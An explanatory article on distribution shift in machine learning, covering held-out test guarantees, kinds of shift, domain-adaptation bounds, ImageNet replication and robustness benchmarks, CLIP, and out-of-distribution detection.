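# Distribution shift: why AI trained on fixed datasets fails in situations it has not seen

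## What a test score on held-out data guarantees

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a machine-learning system's training data came from and those in which it is used. In statistics, a distribution describes how likely each situation is to occur. Spam filters, tumour detectors and chatbots are all trained on data collected at a particular place and time, and the distribution that data came from is called the training distribution. New examples from the training distribution are in-distribution, and examples from any other are out-of-distribution. Error rates often rise on out-of-distribution examples, sometimes steeply. Standard tests don't measure this increase because engineers usually take the test examples from the same collection as the training examples.

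In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024, Sara Beery ranked distribution shift among the biggest open challenges in machine learning. The usual test on held-out data establishes quite a lot under one assumption, and knowing exactly what it establishes helps explain why the problem is hard.

### Fitting a model to a dataset

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the subject with papayas. Someone wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The training data are a finite list of papayas, each with its two measurements and a label, 1 for tasty and 0 for not. A training algorithm then needs a stock of candidate rules, the hypothesis class. One such class contains every rule of the form "tasty if the softness lies between these two values and the colour between those two". For each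 rule the algorithm can work out the share of training papayas that the rule gets wrong, and it picks the rule with the lowest share. This is empirical risk minimisation: choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. In symbols, for a rule h and n labelled examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the algorithm minimises

R_emp(h) = (1/n) · [ loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

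where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or some smoother penalty. A neural network's candidate rules differ in the values of millions or billions of numerical weights, far too many to try one by one, so the algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the average loss. The principle is the same.

A model that predicts whether papayas are tasty is useful only if it works on papayas outside its dataset. Its true risk is its average loss over the whole distribution that papayas come from. As the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains in its chapter *Generalization*, nobody can calculate the true risk, because nobody knows the distribution. Training error is a poor substitute, because a rule that memorizes every training papaya and answers "not tasty" for all others makes no mistakes on the training data but has learned nothing that helps it judge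 new papayas.

Classical theory concerns how large a sample must be for empirical risk minimisation to come close to the best rule in the class (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Its guarantees apply before any testing, but they are of little practical use for deep networks. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, they can require perhaps trillions of examples for networks that in practice do well after thousands. Practitioners therefore set part of the data aside before training and measure the finished model on that part.

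In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, a public dataset with a fixed test. The same work describes the method's spread into the natural sciences, where John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a 2024 Nobel Prize for protein-structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods on such a test.

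### What 10,000 test examples establish

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example, whether in training, testing or use, is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution, like a card drawn from a full deck and put back before the next draw. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia use a diary of meals and allergic reactions to show how easily this assumption fails. Today's illness may depend on yesterday's food, so the days are not independent, and eating habits change over time, so the days are not identically distributed.

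Suppose the assumption holds. Score each test example 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The measured error rate is the average of n such scores, and the true error rate is the value that average would approach if testing went on forever. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between them. For scores that lie between 0 and 1,

Pr( |measured − true| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

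ε = √( ln 40 / 2n ) = √( 3.689 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.0136 for n = 10,000.

At least 95% of the test sets of 10,000 examples that one might draw give a measured error within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The formula for the margin of error does not include the model's size, the difficulty of the task, or how the model reaches its answers. A model that nobody understands gets the same margin as a two-line rule. Held-out testing has served the field well for this reason, but it is also why the score gives so little information about performance on data from any other distribution.

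The inequality applies to a single model that its developers fixed before they looked at the test data, and they can easily break either condition without noticing. If they compare 1,000 models on one test set, the margin that holds for all of them at once grows to about 2.3 points, even when they fixed all 1,000 in advance. If they use earlier test results to design the next model, weaker guarantees apply.

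The other condition is that the test examples are independent. Ten thousand video frames from 100 car journeys don't meet it. If the frames within each journey were near-copies, the effective n would be about 100 and the margin about 13.6 points. Splitting the frames at random also inflates the score, because frames from the same journey end up in both the training and test sets. Beery says she constantly sees this when reviewing ecology papers, and she blames software that splits data at random by default for very inflated expectations. She thinks the test should resemble the intended use. If a system recognises every macaque in one national park and its developers tested it across time, the results support claims about that park in later years, but not about macaques elsewhere.

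She says the assumption that the training distribution equals the test distribution "is never true in the real world". Taken strictly, that must be right, because no two months are identical. The useful question is how the distributions differ, since some differences do little harm and others can be corrected.

### Four kinds of shift

Let x be the input (an image, a patient's symptoms) and y the right answer. The training distribution assigns a probability p(x, y) to each pair. This probability equals p(x) · p(y|x), the frequency of each input times the chance of each answer given that input. It also equals p(y) · p(x|y), the frequency of each answer times the chance of each input given that answer. The standard names for kinds of distribution shift depend on which of these factors changes.

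In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for each input does not. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a system trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but p(x) is very different in the test data.

In label shift, by contrast, the answers change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania derive this definition from the second factorisation. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have both fever and cough, compared with 10% of other patients. In July, when 2% of patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has about a 14% chance of having it. In January, when 30% of patients have flu, the same patient has about a 77% chance. The symptoms of flu have not changed, but the best guess has changed from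 "not flu" to "flu". Correcting for this only requires a new estimate of the share of patients with flu, and the description of the disease can stay the same.

Concept shift occurs when the right answer for the same input changes. Examples in *Dive into Deep Learning* include diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and the names that Americans in different regions use for soft drinks. A translation system's word for a soft drink can be right in one state and wrong in the next. Usage of the term varies, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to the arrival of a new category, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox.

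Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups within the data. A speech recogniser trained mostly on recordings of adults encounters it when used in a primary school. The Pennsylvania notes treat changes over subgroups, like changes over time, as largely separate from the other three kinds of shift. This makes sense because a new mix of groups can change the inputs, the answers or both.

Distribution shift can occur even if the world doesn't change after training. Tamang and colleagues mention a handwriting dataset from which the collectors dropped illegible characters. Real writers still produce them, so the dataset differed from real handwriting from the start. Shift can also develop over time. In their other example, models that forecast electricity demand from past usage and weather become less accurate as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy.

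### The camera at night, and the camera in snow

Take a camera system that errs on 1% of day images and 20% of night images. Night images make up 5% of the data from which its makers drew both the training and the test examples. The test therefore gives

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

A customer then uses the system for a job where half the images come at night, and the error rate becomes

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 20% = 10.5%.

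The system has not changed, and neither has its accuracy on day images or on night images. The test on 10,000 images supported a guarantee that the true error was below about 3.3%. That guarantee still holds for data with 5% night images, but it does not cover the customer's data, which has a different share of them. This change is both a covariate shift and a subpopulation shift.

The makers could have predicted the 10.5% from the test data they already had. They need a weight for each image, equal to how common such images are in use divided by how common they are in the dataset:

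w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

A night image gets the weight 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and a day image gets 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. With these weights, the average error is 10.5%. This method, called importance weighting, requires an estimate of the share of night images in the new job, but no labels from that job.

The same weights can enter the training, so that each night image counts ten times in the average that the algorithm minimises. Without them, one percentage point of error by day adds as much to that average as 19 points by night, so if a model cannot do well at both, training will favour accuracy by day. Shimodaira worked out when weighting helps in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). If no model in the class can express the true relation between input and answer, the ratio of the two frequencies is the best weight,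 given enough data. If one can, equal weights are best, because a model that can be right everywhere has no trade-off to make between day and night, and unequal weights only make the result depend more heavily on fewer examples. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie somewhere between the two.

The rarer a situation is in the test data, the less certain the estimate of error in a world where it is common, because the estimate also relies on fewer examples. An example's weighted score can now range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin ten times as wide, 13.6 points instead of 1.4. The makers can narrow the margin by measuring day and night errors separately. But if 5% of 10,000 test images are from the night, there are only about 500 night images, enough to estimate the night error to within about 6 points.

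If it then snows, the system faces a situation that the dataset does not contain. The support of a distribution is the set of situations that can occur under it, and snow lies outside the support of this one. The weight for a snow image would be its frequency in use divided by zero, and there is no test result for snow to multiply by that weight. The system's error in snow might be 1% or 100%. Even if someone knows that snow will make up 10% of the images and that the rest will keep the old mix of day and night, they can only conclude that the overall error will be between about 1.8% and 11.8%. That range is 10 percentage points wide, which equals the share of snow.

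Many published remedies exclude this case by assumption. In their comparison of methods, Tamang and colleagues list overlap between the old and new inputs as an assumption of domain adaptation, the family of techniques that use unlabelled data from a new setting to adapt a model to it. Collecting photographs of snow solves the problem for snow, but not for other unfamiliar inputs. Beery retells an exchange on Twitter about robot vacuum cleaners that kept running over dog mess and spreading it through the house, until their maker gathered a large and varied dataset of dog mess. One owner replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, since his machine mistook the black stripes on his for cliffs and would not cross them.

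### A bound on the error in a new domain

Importance weighting also assumes that the right answers stay put. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and asked what can still limit the error. Their running example is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users, the source domain, that has to work for a new user, the target domain. There are plenty of labelled source messages, and the new user's messages come without labels. For every classifier h in the hypothesis class, leaving out a term for sampling error that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow, they proved that

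target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ · d + λ.

The source error is what an ordinary held-out test measures.

The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ in ways this class of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers from the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions over all possible pairs. Estimating d requires no labels, so unlabelled messages from both users are enough. In practice, the researchers trained a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If it can hardly do so, the domains are close. This shortcut, if anything, underestimates d, because computing a safe upper limit is intractable for the classifiers they used.

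The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the two domains that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both the old users' mail and the new user's.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. Let h* be the best joint classifier. First, the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. Second, by the definition of d, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half of d. Third, their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

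λ is the one term that nobody can measure beforehand, because it depends on how well the best joint classifier performs on the target, and measuring that requires labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough labelled target data would not need to adapt a source classifier, so they had to argue from knowledge of the task that λ was small. Their experiments classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target and other product types as sources. They treated λ as negligible because a single good classifier probably exists for all these products, since reviewers use many of the same words to praise a novel or a deep fryer.

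Even then, the bound was too loose to give a useful estimate of the error. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate expected from tossing a coin. The bound did correctly predict that more distant sources would give higher errors on clothing. It also led to a sensible rule for mixing data. With settings close to those of the experiment, the bound implies that once about 3,130 labelled target reviews are available, it is best to ignore the source reviews, however many there are.

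Later researchers found a way to shrink the measurable terms, but it can increase λ. A popular approach trains a network to convert source and target inputs into internal features that look alike, which drives d towards zero. The network might, however, match cartoon dogs with photographed cats and cartoon cats with photographed dogs. The two sets of features would then coincide, so d would be zero, and a classifier that labelled every photograph correctly would label every cartoon incorrectly. Any classifier using these features would be wrong on the cartoons wherever it was right on the matching photographs, so λ would equal 1, and no unlabelled data could reveal it. This case is extreme, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that λ, which people often assume is tiny, can become substantial as features become more transferable. *A survey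 on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes from the bound itself that reducing the divergence is not enough when no single classifier does well on both domains. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) goes further and concludes that if the joint error is too large, a source-trained classifier can never be approximately correct on the target.

For the camera in snow, the bound leads to the same conclusion as the earlier result. Almost any reasonable class of classifiers can tell snow scenes from bare ones, so d is close to its maximum of 2, half of d is close to 1, and the error is at most roughly 100%. The system may still work well in snow, but there is no way to know from the data in hand.

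### Failure without any shift

If the same camera were trained on two years of images from a town where it snows once in twenty years, its dataset would probably contain no snow either. But snow would belong to the support of the training distribution, with a small probability, so a snowfall would not be a distribution shift, just an event the sample was too short to include. Nobody can tell from the dataset alone whether it comes from this town or from one where snow is impossible. The difference matters for the remedy, because more years of local images would eventually include snow only in the town where it can fall.

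A held-out score offers little protection against failures in rare situations. If a situation appears in one image in a thousand and the system fails on it every time, the error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice when the margin of error is 1.4 points. Such failures hardly matter when sorting a photo album, but the average error rate is the wrong measure for a driving system that has to detect a child behind a parked car.

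Rarity comes in two forms that are easy to confuse because they have similar names. One, the long tail, consists of many kinds of thing that are each rare but together make up a large share of cases. Surnames are like this, and so are the odd objects that turn up on roads. A finite sample misses many of these kinds, and statisticians call the total probability of the kinds it misses the missing mass. Beery worries about the long tail in medicine, where some research suggests that doctors who come to rely on a decision-support tool stop paying attention and miss unusual cases that matter.

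A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than under any exponential. Under an exponential decline, each further step in size cuts the probability by the same factor, so very large values soon become practically impossible. In a heavy tail, a single event can dominate the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, so one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a room combined. Adult height does not, so one very tall person barely changes the average of a crowd.

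Heavy tails also undermine the guarantee, because Hoeffding's inequality requires known limits on every observation. A score of right or wrong has such limits, but flood damage and trading losses have no known maximum, or one so high that the resulting margin of error is useless. The average loss can then look stable over many quiet years until a single year's loss exceeds the total of all the others.

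## Image classifiers tested on new photographs

For most of the 2010s, computer vision researchers measured their progress on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for testing. They tested successive models on the same 50,000 images, and the best passed 80% accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether those scores would hold on new images by building a second test set with the original procedure. If the new images had come from exactly the same distribution, and nobody had tuned models to the old ones, the scores should have changed by only about one percentage point.

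### The ImageNet test, rebuilt

Recht and colleagues searched for new photographs on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied images for ImageNet. They considered only photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as ImageNet's, because cars and mobile phones have changed since the late 2000s. Many search results had little to do with the search term, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how obviously it shows the category.

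The grids also contained some of the old test images, so the researchers had selection frequencies for both old and new images. For each category, they picked ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, then removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting test set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2.

Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a more lenient measure, which counts a model as right if any of its five best guesses is correct, the top model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

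Chance can't explain this, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is about one point. A more popular suspicion was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same images for years, which breaks the condition that a model must be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. But in that case the later models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Across the models, the new accuracy followed the old one closely:

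new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Models are often tuned on it because doing so takes little compute. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one, even further from what overfitting predicts. They acknowledged that overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same number of points would not change these ratios.

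The remaining explanation was the images themselves. The researchers assembled two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only how they used the selection frequency. The set with an average frequency of 0.73 gave the drop of about 12 points. At 0.85 the drop was 3 points, and at 0.93, with the most obvious images, accuracy rose 2 points above the original. All three sets had correct labels. A data-cleaning decision that few readers of a paper would notice therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the difference in accuracy between the best and worst convolutional networks invented after AlexNet.

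This is odd, because the test set with the 12-point drop was the one matched to the original on selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a subtle mistake in the matching. Selection frequency, based on ten workers, is only a noisy estimate of how obvious an image is. Most images in the raw Flickr pool are not very obvious, so when one of them gets a high score, chance probably raised it. An ImageNet photograph with the same score had already passed a quality filter, so its true value is probably higher. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair and two-headed coins ten times each, then keeping only the fair coins that came up heads every time. Those fair coins match the two-headed ones on the first ten flips, but on later flips they come up heads only about half the time.

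"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" reports a second measurement, with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original experiment had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, the paper estimates that only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 percentage points of lost accuracy remain unexplained.

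The correction mostly changes the explanation of the drop. The models' accuracy still fell by nearly 12 points on correctly labelled pictures that were a little less obvious than the old ones. People seem less affected. In a small test by Recht and colleagues on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was almost the same on the old images as on the new images that the models misclassified most often.

### Odd poses and synthetic snow

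ImageNetV2 was meant to reproduce ImageNet's conditions, but *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately changed them. People who post photographs online tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a dining room, and a classifier can use those habits as clues. For ObjectNet, 5,982 crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes. An app randomly assigned one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, and drew a box on the phone screen to show how the object should lie. About half of the pictures passed checking, leaving 50,000 images of 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

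On those 113 categories, accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable settings, most of the lost accuracy came back, so the staging seems to be the cause. Seven people who named the objects in the pictures were right about 95% of the time.

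A little extra training didn't close the gap. One network's accuracy rose from 29% to 39% after training on eight ObjectNet images per category, and to only 50% after 64. On eleven other datasets, eight images per category typically added about 37 percentage points.

Part of the drop occurs because many of the photographs contain other objects, and a classifier that outputs "table" for a hammer on a table isn't entirely wrong. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, cropped the images to the object in question and recovered about 10 to 15 points of the reported loss. A later analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), allowed for a gain of at most 30 points and still found a gap of at least 15 points.

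Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took a cheaper route and damaged existing photographs by computer. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test images, including blur, fog, snow, electronic noise and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Fog hides an object more than extra brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. They therefore divided by the errors of AlexNet. For a model f and a corruption c, with E(f, c, s) as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

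CE(f, c) = [ E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5) ] / [ E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5) ].

A model's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates in fog divided by the sum of AlexNet's. If the model's error rates were 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and AlexNet's were 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the model's corruption error would be 200/350, or 57%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions.

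ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7%. Its error on undamaged images was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, then, errors fell by almost half on clean photographs but by less than a quarter on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, to measure only the deterioration. ResNet was almost no better than AlexNet by that measure.

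They asked others not to train on the 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that training a network on one kind of blur does not prepare it for other kinds, so a model that passes the snow test because it was trained on computer-drawn snow may still fail when real snow covers the lens.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship in the ImageNetV2 results turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of it, 1,060 models fell on a line that accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images taken in later years, the figure was 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by its most similar training examples, fell on the same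 line as deep networks. More training data of the same kind, longer training and different settings changed a model's accuracy on both test sets, but the model stayed on the same line.

Theory had not predicted anything so regular. The loose bound of Ben-David and colleagues allows almost any pattern.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty and every classifier j a skill sⱼ, and suppose that the classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(sⱼ − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average accuracy is

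accuracy = Φ( (sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides puts accuracy on what statisticians call a probit scale, where it is a straight-line function of skill. A second test set with a different μ and σ gives another straight-line function of the same skill, so each classifier's rescaled accuracy on one set is a straight-line function of its rescaled accuracy on the other. Miller and colleagues plotted their results on this scale because the lines fit much better there.

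The derivation assumes that a single number captures everything that matters about a classifier. If two classifiers do equally well on the old images but rely on different clues, and only one of those clues still works on the new images, there is no reason to expect accuracy on the old and new images to follow a line. Miller and colleagues found cases that seem to fit this description. On tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. The line also disappeared for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10, most clearly for random pixel noise. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

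Where a line exists, it provides a fairer way to judge methods that claim to make models robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, pointed out that researchers often credited a method with robustness when it had only made the model better at everything. They defined effective robustness as accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

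ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β( acc_standard(f) ),

where β is the line fitted to ordinary models. They imagine one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under a shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests. Take the ImageNetV2 line above as β, and the predictions are

β(80%) = 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% and β(90%) = 1.11 × 90 − 20.2 = 79.7%.

The first model has an effective robustness of 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points, and the second has 76 − 79.7 = −3.7. (Taori and colleagues fitted their lines on a rescaled axis, so their figures would differ a little.)

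"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 came from methods meant to improve robustness. Robustness to computer-generated image damage carried over weakly, if at all, to shifts in real photographs. Some models had high effective robustness, meaning they were more accurate on shifted images than their standard test accuracy predicted, but were still no more accurate on those images than ordinary models. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it, produced an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But it lowered overall accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points worse on that test than they would have without it.

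Training on larger and more diverse data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2-style shifts, a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 percentage points higher than expected from its accuracy on the original test. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one scored 1.1 points higher than expected and the other scored 0.2 points lower.

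### CLIP and the contents of the web

In early 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model whose results were far above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP learned from images and their accompanying text on the web instead of from a fixed list of categories. One part of the network turns images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training moves each image's list closer to its own caption's list and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short description of every category and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. CLIP can therefore attempt ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot use.

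Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts. The best CLIP model and ResNet-101, a conventional ImageNet network, both scored 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test. On ImageNetV2, where the trend line predicts 64.4% for models with that score, ResNet-101 scored 64.3% and CLIP scored 70.1%. On ObjectNet, ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%.

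Effective robustness is an imperfect description of CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101, because ImageNet is the training distribution for ResNet-101 but just another test set for CLIP. The difference on ObjectNet is too large for this mismatch to explain fully, but the size of CLIP's advantage depends on which test is treated as standard.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways besides its use of captions, which people were quick to credit for its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) isolated the effect of captions by comparing models trained on the same ImageNet photographs, some with accompanying text and some with ordinary category labels. On most natural shifts, both kinds fell on the same line, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Language supervision alone added no robustness, so the variety of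 the training images is the most likely explanation. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues had found, though the results for their two Google networks show that other factors matter too.

If CLIP does better because its training data is more varied, that may be slightly disappointing, since tests that were out-of-distribution for an ImageNet model may be in-distribution for CLIP. A training set drawn from the whole web probably contains sketches, cartoons and hammers photographed from odd angles. Barbu and colleagues anticipated a more extreme version of this problem, in which the test images themselves end up in training sets. They put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet image so that others could find the copies.

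For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed from a public web dataset the images that most resembled the test images, until the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet is, and trained CLIP on what remained. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies can't be the main reason for CLIP's success. A 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed whole styles instead. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that much of the original performance came from training on examples of the tested style. Together the experiments suggest that CLIP can recognize a dog in a sketch without having trained on a near-copy of that sketch, but does much better if it has trained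 on other sketches.

That would also explain why the advantage appears on some shifts but not others. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) confirms that zero-shot CLIP models are well above the line when averaged over five natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested them more broadly and found that, outside the natural shifts, they were generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models.

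### Predicting accuracy without labels

Drawing the line requires labelled images from the new setting. A hospital or a wildlife park usually has many new images but few labels, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the images alone.

One method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Researchers use labelled data from the old setting to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new images above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on those images. Another method uses pairs of models. How often two models give the same answer can be measured without labels, and for many shifts the rates of agreement before and after fall on nearly the same line as the accuracies. Researchers can then use the agreement line in place of the accuracy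 line.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models, with a correlation of 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for the exact reverse. The agreement method scored 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.973 on ObjectNet. The confidence threshold scored 0.993 on ImageNetV2 but 0.794 on ObjectNet. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7, which Yu and colleagues counted as effective.

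The methods fail where they are most needed. None worked on the wildlife camera photographs. On the hospital slides, for which Miller and colleagues had found no linear relationship, the agreement method scored −0.637, so a hospital that used it to choose a model would tend to pick a bad one. Results were worst for subpopulation shifts in which a group breaks a pattern that holds in most of the training data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people are women, and models trained on it tend to label blond men as not blond. They do so with high confidence, so any method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy fails.

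Most users also want to know more than how models rank. With a correlation of 0.99, they can pick the best of 100 models and still not know whether it is right 90% of the time or 60%.

### An image of no known class

All the tests described so far use images that belong to one of the model's categories. A classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs will still label a photograph of a fox as one or the other. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such images, usually by computing a score for each image and rejecting those on the wrong side of a threshold.

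The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number per category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [ exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) ].

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, and the formula has no option for "none of these". One workaround is to reject an image if its highest probability is too low. This works surprisingly well, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not their overall size. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives logits of 10 for cat and 2 for dog, and a photograph of a fox gives 4 and −4. The difference is 8 both times, so the model assigns each photograph a 99.97% probability of being a cat.

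The energy score keeps the part that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log[ exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) ].

The energy score is about −10 for the cat and −4 for the fox. Familiar images tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy, so a threshold of −7 would accept the cat and reject the fox. The score fails when an unfamiliar image also produces large logits, which can happen.

Researchers usually report two measures of such detectors. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen foreign image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of foreign images the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

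Neither measure accounts for how rare foreign images are. Suppose this false-positive rate is 20% and 100 of 10,000 images are foreign. The detector rejects 80 of the foreign images but also 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which is 495. Only about one in seven rejected images is therefore foreign, and the detector still accepts 20 foreign images.

Generative models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to their training images, even though they learn the distribution of the images themselves, p(x), and so should assign low probabilities to anything foreign. Nalisnick and colleagues found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), where models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 training images.

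A high probability density from one of these models does not prove that an image resembles the training data, because in spaces with many dimensions the densest point can be unlike any typical sample. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the most likely image would have 0 everywhere, yet practically every sample would lie at a distance of about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it. Pictures of house numbers vary little from pixel to pixel, so they can lie closer to the densest region than real photographs of frogs do.

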